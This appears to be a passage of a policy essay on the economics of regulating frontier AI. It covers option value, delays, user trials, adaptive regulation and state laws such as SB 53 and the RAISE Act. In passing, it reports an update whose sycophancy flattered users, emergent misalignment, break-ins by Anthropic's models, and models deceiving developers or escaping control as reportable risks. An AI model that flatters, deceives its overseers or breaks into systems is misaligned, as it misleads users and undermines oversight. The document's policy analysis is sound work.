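Some legal scholars would create a specialized agency, like the FDA, for the most capable systems, because developers might be unable to pay for harm from hazards they never considered. But a government could also address that problem by licensing companies rather than models, and requiring each company to have enough assets or insurance. For the invented model, about $1.1bn in assets or insurance would be enough to make a strictly liable developer run the tests. Shavell considers minimum asset requirements rather blunt, because they also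 exclude small firms whose products would do more good than harm.

### Option value

The economic case for waiting doesn't depend on maximin. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Because development can't be undone, developing now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and that chance has a value of its own. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

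Suppose p is 10%. Releasing the invented model untested is worth $200m on average, and testing it first raises that to $284m. If a year's research would reveal the hazard for certain, and the delay cost $100m, waiting would be worth $290m. An official who asks only whether the release does more good than harm will approve it and miss the better option.

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that expecting to learn more later can justify either more or less caution now. People who expect to learn more can correct their course later, so they have less reason to hold back today. But they also have reason to avoid choices that would leave them badly placed if the news is bad. Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. In a standard class of cases without strict irreversibility, the second effect is larger only if people's prudence, meaning their tendency to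 save more when the future looks less certain, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

Both releasing an AI model and delaying its release can have irreversible effects. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back weights it has published. Even switching a model off doesn't undo $2bn of harm. If release is delayed, patients may die before a model helps somebody find a cure.

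### Learning before use and learning from use

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but might turn out to be dangerous, and some industries that adopt it might be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, and usually to speed up as confidence grows. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose.

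Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that the value of waiting depends heavily on whether researchers could learn about harms over time without anybody using the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". If people discover harms only by using AI, delaying adoption postpones both the harm and its discovery.

Gans's model has two periods. Suppose AI brings $100m of benefits in each period but, if it is harmful, also does $400m of damage in each period in which people use it. If nobody could learn anything, a planner would adopt it only when the chance of harm was below 25%. Now suppose that full use in the first period would certainly reveal any harm, and that people could then stop. At a 30% chance of harm, the first period loses $20m on average. But there is a 70% chance that AI proves safe and brings $100m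 in the second period, so adoption is worth $50m overall. By this arithmetic it pays to adopt AI whenever the chance of harm is below 40%. (The formula printed in Gans's draft gives a higher limit because of a wrong sign.)

The results are more mixed if adoption is irreversible and wider use makes discovery more likely. With the same figures, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% should start at about two-thirds of full use instead of adopting AI everywhere at once. A planner who puts it at 26% would refuse AI if there were nothing to learn, but here should start at just under half of full use. At 30%, the planner should refuse AI.

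Gans is right that nobody can assume time alone will reveal a hazard. But in Gans's model the damage is spread over time, so stopping after the first period avoids half of it. That fits the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation. The invented model's hazard, however, does all its damage in one event, so stopping once use had revealed it would avoid none of the damage.

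Real hazards seem to include both those that experiments can reveal and those that emerge only after release. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment through experiments, although they needed OpenAI to give the public access to the model first. The sycophancy of OpenAI's update became clear only after release. Gans expects learning in the lab to be weakest where AI interacts with human behaviour, because people may respond to a widely used system in ways that no small study would show.

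### A year's delay

Suppose a licensor could hold the invented model back for a year, at a cost of $100m in lost benefits, and researchers would certainly find any hazard in that time. The only other cost would be the $100m fix, needed only if the model has a hazard. If the probability of a hazard is p, the expected cost of waiting is 100 + 100p in millions of dollars. The expected cost of testing and releasing now is 30 + 860p, including the harm from hazards that the tests miss. Waiting is cheaper when p is above about 9%.

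If nothing can be learned without using the model, the developer knows no more at the end of the year than at the start. It tests and releases the model as it would have done a year earlier, and the delay has cost $100m.

| p | Test and release now ($m) | Wait a year, hazard certain to be found ($m) | Wait a year, nothing learned ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47 | 102 | 147 |
| 5% | 73 | 105 | 173 |
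| 10% | 116 | 110 | 216 |
| 20% | 202 | 120 | 302 |

Most delays would fall between these extremes. Suppose the year's research replaces the tests and might miss the hazard. If p is 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if the research has at least about a 78% chance of finding the hazard. If p is 10%, that chance must be at least about 97%. If the research is no better than the existing tests, which find 60% of hazards, waiting is never worthwhile.

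The licensor has to judge how likely the hazard is and how likely a year's research is to find it. The second is often easier to estimate. If researchers have a particular experiment in mind, they can say how long it will take and what it could detect. If nobody can name any research they would do during the year, the licensor should doubt that much will be learned by waiting.

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, suggest breakeven analysis for rules whose benefits nobody can estimate. You calculate how high p would have to be for the rule to break even, 9% in this case, and ask whether that is believable. Here the method doesn't settle the question, because 9% is well inside the range of 0.5% to 20% that the experts agreed on in the previous section.

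The rules for choosing without settling on a single probability give different answers here too. Maxmin expected utility favours the year's delay even when the research is certain to succeed, because waiting costs at most $120m, compared with $202m for testing and releasing now. Minimax regret narrowly favours testing and releasing now, which could turn out at most $82m worse than the best option, compared with $90.5m for waiting.

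Gibson and Tang favor caution because AI might do near-existential harm. They also treat regulation as an option that governments can delay, expand, revise or abandon. A licensing agency that follows this advice must be willing to reopen its decisions, including refusals.

### What waiting can cost

The $100m represents the benefits people would have had from the model during the year. Opponents of precaution think regulators ignore such losses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, has argued that speculative concerns shouldn't hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto calls this the mirror image of the super-strong precautionary principle, because it gives almost no weight to one kind of mistake.

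Liability can also discourage innovation. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A fair comparison would therefore count the useful products that developers abandon under each system as well as those a licensor blocks.

Delay can also create risks. If the licensor holds back the hypothetical model and customers switch to an equally dangerous foreign one that they wouldn't otherwise have used, the delay costs $100m and prevents no harm. Carpenter expects developers to move to places with lighter requirements, and thinks international agreement would matter much more for AI than for drugs because harm from a model can spread across borders.

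Licensing may also protect established companies. Tests costing $30m are 7.5% of the value of a $400m model, but 75% of the value of a $40m one. A large developer can absorb that cost and may even welcome it. Awkwardly, a system that drives out small developers also makes the licensor's job easier, since, as Carpenter points out, licensing works better with few producers.

Carpenter expects early AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because companies, professions and regulators haven't yet spent decades adapting to each other. That is plausible for the first few years, but a company that has paid for its licence soon has a reason to defend the licensing requirement.

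### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

The head of a leading developer has now asked for some of these restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

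Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The plan therefore includes a veto and a short compulsory wait, but consists mostly of lighter rules.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. At the invented model's rate of $100m a year, a six-week delay would cost about $11.5m. If p was 5% and the tests had found nothing, the delay would be worthwhile if it gave researchers about a 30% chance of finding a hazard the tests had missed.

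The delay probably does little to slow the field as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors haven't stopped training. But a delay that doesn't postpone a danger can still help if the company uses the time well. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

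The case for short waits depends on believing that careful work can make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If six weeks or 90 days of work would leave the main hazards undiscovered, a short wait would have most of the drawbacks of precaution and few of the benefits.

The political prospects are uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's appeal got an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that federal legislation has largely stalled, but this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

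David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is more plausible for compulsory audits and embedded evaluators, because Anthropic could afford them more easily than a small competitor could and already has evaluators in place. It is less plausible for a compulsory wait before using a much stronger model, which would hold back the leading companies most, including Anthropic.

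## Adaptive regulation and learning from limited use

A licensor that holds back a model also prevents people from learning from its use. Adaptive regulation is meant to gain that knowledge while limiting the danger. In their slides for *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener define it as a process in which regulators collect and analyse data and adjust policy as they learn.

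Adaptive regulation has four parts. Somebody gathers evidence, for example through trials, inspections or accident reports. Officials review the rules on a schedule, so that a rule doesn't survive just because nobody reconsidered it. Specific events, such as a model passing a test of hacking ability, trigger a change before the next scheduled review. Finally, the regulator has the power to tighten or loosen the rules, so that it can act on what it learns.

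Legislators can also make triggers automatic. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest suggests passing laws today that are structured like a decision tree, with different rules taking effect depending on what AI turns out to do. This would avoid a slow debate later, but legislators can only write rules for effects they have thought of.

### Extreme risks and firms that react

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a George Washington University paper on technologies from climate to AI, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. People know little about a new technology at first, and it keeps changing, so a rule that suits it today may not suit it in two years.

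The paper gives separate advice for extreme risks, because learning about a catastrophe from experience would mean letting it happen. It advises regulators to first specify the extreme outcome and then plan for it, for instance by working through scenarios. This approach is close to Carpenter's "speculative pathology", and neither gives a probability for the outcome.

The paper also warns that firms may evade a rule or campaign against it. California's law on frontier AI, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer might stop training just below that figure. The paper therefore advises regulators to plan for coping with harm as well as preventing it.

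That advice also helps with hazards nobody has imagined, because some ways of coping don't depend on knowing what will go wrong. Marchant and Stevens (2017) recommend "resilience" measures for unpredictable risks, including procedures for detecting problems early. One resilience measure for an AI company is to keep its previous model ready so that it can switch users back within hours.

### A trial on 5% of users

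Suppose the developer of the invented model first releases it to 5% of users. The trial costs $40m in delay and reveals the hazard if it is present. In that case, the developer pays $100m for the fix before releasing the model to everyone.

If harm grows with the number of users, the hazard does $100m of harm during the trial, 5% of $2bn. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of the trial is 40 + 200p, compared with 30 + 860p for running the tests and then releasing the model to everyone. The trial is cheaper than testing and then releasing when p is above about 1.5%, and cheaper than releasing with no precautions when p is above about 2.2%.

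If a single event can do the full $2bn of harm no matter how few people use the model, the trial is always worse, because it reveals the hazard only when the disaster happens. Its expected cost is then 40 + 2,100p.

| p | Release without tests ($m) | Test, then release ($m) | Trial, harm grows with users ($m) | Trial, one event does all the harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 39 | 42 | 61 |
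| 2% | 40 | 47 | 44 | 82 |
| 5% | 100 | 73 | 50 | 145 |
| 20% | 400 | 202 | 80 | 460 |

Many hazards probably fall between these cases. Suppose that, if the hazard is present, the trial has a 5% chance of setting off the full disaster and otherwise might produce small incidents that reveal the hazard. With p at 5%, the trial is better than the tests only if there is at least about a 75% chance that these incidents occur and are understood as warnings. A regulator considering a trial should therefore ask whether the hazard would cause small incidents before a disaster.

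Learning from limited use also requires measuring the right thing. The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release seemed to like it, but partly because it flattered them, which was the hazard.

### When to require a trial

A trial that a regulator supervises and limits is often called a sandbox. Britain's financial regulator introduced sandboxes in 2015 for new financial products, and more than 50 regulators have since copied the idea. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out when a regulator should require a sandbox for AI.

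The model has two periods, a single developer and a large population. Each user benefits from the AI, but the expected harm to society rises in proportion to the number of users, and nobody knows how large that harm is. A bigger trial is more likely to produce useful evidence, though each extra participant adds less than the one before. After the first period, the developer can withdraw the AI. Developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

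You can solve the model by starting with the second period. By then the regulator has whatever evidence the first period produced. It allows a full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw the AI.

In the first period, the regulator allows an immediate full release if the benefits already exceed the expected harm. If they don't, it permits a trial, because the evidence may show that the AI is safer than people feared. Suppose the two periods matter equally, and a trial on a share s of the population produces evidence with probability s^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The best share is then

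s = (αG / C)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of 100%. C is the expected loss from each user in the first period, after counting the user's benefit. G is the expected gain per user from being able to decide with the evidence in the second period.

For example, suppose each user gains $10 per period and does either $4 or $22 of harm to society, with equal probability. The average harm is $13, so C is $3. If a trial reveals which figure is right, the regulator will release the AI only in the $4 case, where each user brings a net gain of $6. That case has a probability of one half, so G is also $3. With α at 0.5, the best trial covers 25% of the population. If the worse figure were $34 instead of $22, C would be $9 and the best trial would cover less than 3%.

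Suppose the regulator makes the developer pay for all harm instead of limiting the trial. If the developer shares the regulator's beliefs, this works perfectly. But a developer who puts the chance of the $22 case at only 20% expects to pay $7.60 per user, so it releases the AI to everyone at once. Liability fails here because the developer expects to pay less than the regulator expects it to, even though it can pay in full and victims always win in court.

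The regulator would need to know each developer's beliefs to set the right tax in advance. If it charged $13 per user, its own estimate of the harm, this developer would run a trial on 64% of the population, because it is confident that the results will be good. A tax of about $14.80 would reduce the trial to 25%, but a developer with other beliefs would need a different tax. The regulator can't simply ask developers what they believe, because they could lower their tax by pretending to be worried. A 25% limit doesn't require this information, because every developer in the model wants at least that many users and would stop at the limit.

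Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that requiring a trial, then deciding whether to release or withdraw the AI, achieves the best outcome for society as measured by the regulator's beliefs. When the hazards are unknown to everyone, nobody can tell beforehand whether the regulator's estimate is better than the developer's. If the optimistic developer is right about the 20%, society should have released the AI immediately, and the trial delays benefits for most of the population.

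Even so, the model fits shared ignorance better than most of the economics of regulation does. The trial is meant to produce public evidence that neither the developer nor the regulator had, rather than to reveal what the developer already knows. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce damages. These conditions are close to the ones Shavell had in mind.

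The result depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which excludes hazards that can do all their damage in one event. It also depends on being able to withdraw the AI. If release is irreversible, a trial has no value in the model, and the regulator can only allow the AI or forbid it.

### When the developer learns in private

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the results of the trial. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a developer that learns privately while developing a technology. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will discover, how quickly, or whether it will discover anything.

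In the basic model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator start with the same probability that it is harmful. Nobody can undo development. Good news makes each side want to develop the technology further, but the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information. The regulator can charge the developer according to how far it develops the technology, but can't make the charge depend on whether the technology later proves harmful. The regulator judges each rule by how well it would work under the worst possible pattern of learning.

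The best rule turns out to be simple. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing more until it reaches a hard limit, and can't go beyond that limit. The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer might learn nothing. No rule can therefore guarantee the regulator more than it could get in that case, which sets a ceiling.
2. The regulator reaches this ceiling by setting the limit where the combined expected benefit to both sides is greatest, given what they know at the start. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by going that far.
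3. If the developer gets bad news before the limit, it may choose to stop. Since it is the keener of the two, the regulator would want it to stop as well. A charge for each further step could spoil this by making the developer stop too soon.
4. If the developer gets good news, it goes no further than the limit, as it would have done with no news.

Whatever the developer learns, the regulator therefore does at least as well as if the developer had learned nothing.

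The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, meaning evidence that would persuade the developer but not the regulator. Suppose the developer of the invented model expects lawsuits to make it pay for only a quarter of any harm. The developer then gains from release whenever p is below 80%, while society gains only when p is below 20%. If evidence reduced p from 85% to 50%, the developer would release the model, even though this would cost society $600m on average.

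Without a hard limit, the regulator does worst when each stretch without a disaster makes the developer just optimistic enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses can then be unlimited, even under some taxes that rise steadily with development. A tax that rises steeply enough can protect the regulator because it works much like a limit.

In the adaptive version of the rule, the regulator also learns, and it moves the limit as its own beliefs change, not merely because the developer says it has become more confident. The regulator therefore needs its own expertise, because if it can't assess evidence, it has no good reason ever to raise the limit.

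The rule is robust to ignorance about what the developer will learn, but not to ignorance about the hazard, because the regulator still needs a starting probability, p. Officials who put p at 0.5% would set a very different limit from those who put it at 20%, and the theory gives no way to choose between these values. The regulator also needs something to measure, and Koh and Sanguanmoo mention the computing power a developer uses to train a model and the number of people who use a product. Computing power is the less reliable guide, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

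### What developers have to report

Existing rules for frontier AI mostly gather information and don't limit development or use. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to review it every year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

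New York's version is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that office must agree to any change in the three-month schedule. A large developer that breaks the reporting rules can face a penalty of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

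The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents. The code lists four main kinds of risk, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks, and developers are expected to look for others.

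| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What revision follows | From 2027, yearly recommendations on which models and developers to cover | From 2028, yearly recommendations on any part of the law, as well as the office's own rules | The AI Office encourages reviews, but the AI Act sets no date for them |

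New York comes closest to having all four parts of adaptive regulation, because its office can gather evidence, recommend changes to the law and make some rules itself. California's review covers only the definitions used to determine whom the law applies to, and the legislature would have to act for its recommendations to take effect.

The state laws are less useful for discovering new hazards. Both define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage. The risk must also come from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escaping control. Developers must report incidents that fit this definition, along with certain deaths, injuries and cases of a model deceiving its developer.

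The break-ins by Anthropic's models probably wouldn't have qualified, since they apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1bn of damage. But small, strange incidents like these are the best warning a regulator could get of a hazard nobody has described. A law meant to help regulators find such hazards would need to provide for reports of surprising behaviour even when it did little harm.

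### Setting a trigger

Both states leave developers to define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

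A regulation triggered by an observed change may take effect too late. Even after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR couldn't be sure whether the company's pace of improvement had doubled. If a law had required action once the pace doubled, Anthropic could have argued that this hadn't happened yet, and officials could have argued that it had happened long before.

A trigger based on a forecast can take effect sooner, but outsiders can't easily check the forecast. Another company with the same evidence might have decided it hadn't met the threshold. Anthropic's announcement is more credible because the company had an interest in avoiding restrictions, although news of rapid progress may also appeal to investors.

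One compromise is to require less burdensome measures when a danger is expected, and more burdensome ones only once it has been observed. If a developer or a regulator expected a dangerous speed-up, the developer would have to report more often and admit outside evaluators. A ban on further training would require stronger evidence. The most serious measures could still be delayed, but the extra reports might shorten the delay.

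### Slow agencies and fast lobbyists

Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that American agencies often wait too long to regulate new technologies because they need a lot of information to justify a rule. In the meantime, the industry grows and gains political influence, so by the time an agency has the evidence, the industry can block the rule. Wansley's examples include fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles.

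This is a serious problem for any plan to collect evidence first and tighten the rules later. To address it, *Regulation of Emerging Risks* proposes letting agencies experiment and impose moratoria. For AI, that suggests starting with a limit, such as a trial on 5% of users, and loosening it as evidence arrives. The company then has a reason to produce evidence quickly, whereas a company that starts with no limit benefits from delay. California and New York have so far chosen to start with reports and no limit.

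Even a planned review may change little. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that rules are often hard to agree on, so institutions tend to keep them even when new evidence favours a change. Reports can also become a formality. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that environmental impact assessments, which were supposed to help governments judge risks in advance, have sometimes become largely procedural.

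When lawmakers revise a rule, companies get another chance to weaken it. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling back the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. The final version has lower fines than the original proposal and no longer requires outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

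Lobbying affects permanent rules too, so it isn't a reason to avoid reviews. But legislators should consider what happens if a review ends in deadlock. Companies gain by prolonging the argument if a limit expires unless officials renew it, whereas a limit that stays until officials have evidence for lifting it gives companies a reason to settle the argument.

### Evidence from an interested party

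Most of the evidence under these laws comes from developers. They decide how to test their models, how to interpret the results and, within limits, what to redact before publication. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can truthfully describe an inadequate test.

The case for adaptive limits is weaker if the developer selects the evidence that the regulator sees. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator moves the limit only when its own beliefs change, which protects it from an overconfident developer. But a developer that selects the evidence behind those beliefs can move the limit indirectly. Officials would find this harder to notice without the outside audits that New York dropped.

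A trial with users partly solves the problem, because the regulator can decide in advance what to measure and have someone else collect the results. Users can also report problems directly, and both state laws let the public report critical safety incidents. Ramakrishnan's proposed penalties for failing to investigate would also help, since a developer would gain less from a trial that couldn't reveal any problems.

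Companies sometimes hold trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about risks before a wider release. The project shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept the commercial cost of a limited release, but Anthropic set the terms of the trial itself.

### Models that nobody can recall

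Adaptive regulation works badly when a developer publishes its model's weights. Anyone in the first 5% of users can copy the weights and pass them on, so the trial may not stay at 5%. If the trial reveals a hazard, the developer can fix its own copy but not the copies other people hold.

A regulator could require a trial period in which people use a model on the developer's own computers before the developer publishes the weights. The trial would be informative only if people used the model much as they would afterwards. For example, they would need to be able to fine-tune it, because Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models, and a trial limited to ordinary conversation would have missed it.

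Some risks would remain, because a person with the weights can remove safeguards and run the model where nobody is watching. Once the weights are public, officials can still adapt other rules, such as security standards for likely targets, but they can no longer control the model. Publishing weights therefore deserves more caution than adding users to a model that the developer can switch off.

### Rules that keep changing

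Companies may find it hard to plan if the rules keep changing. A developer deciding whether to spend $300m to build a model worth $400m would give up if it thought a new rule had more than a 25% chance of blocking the release. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and challenges the assumption that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. On this view, the greater danger is that new law will stifle useful technology.

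Arbitrary rule changes do risk discouraging development. But if a rule tightens only when evidence of danger grows, some discouragement is desirable, because developers should hesitate to build a model that may turn out to be unsafe. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), which supports flexible rules, acknowledges that they could also result in too little oversight.

Fixed review dates and published triggers help developers plan, because developers then know when the rules might change and what would cause the change. Liability often gives them less notice, since a developer may learn what counted as reasonable care only from a verdict years after release. A regulator could also let a model that has passed its trial stay on the market when the general rules tighten, unless new evidence shows that the model itself is more dangerous than the trial suggested.
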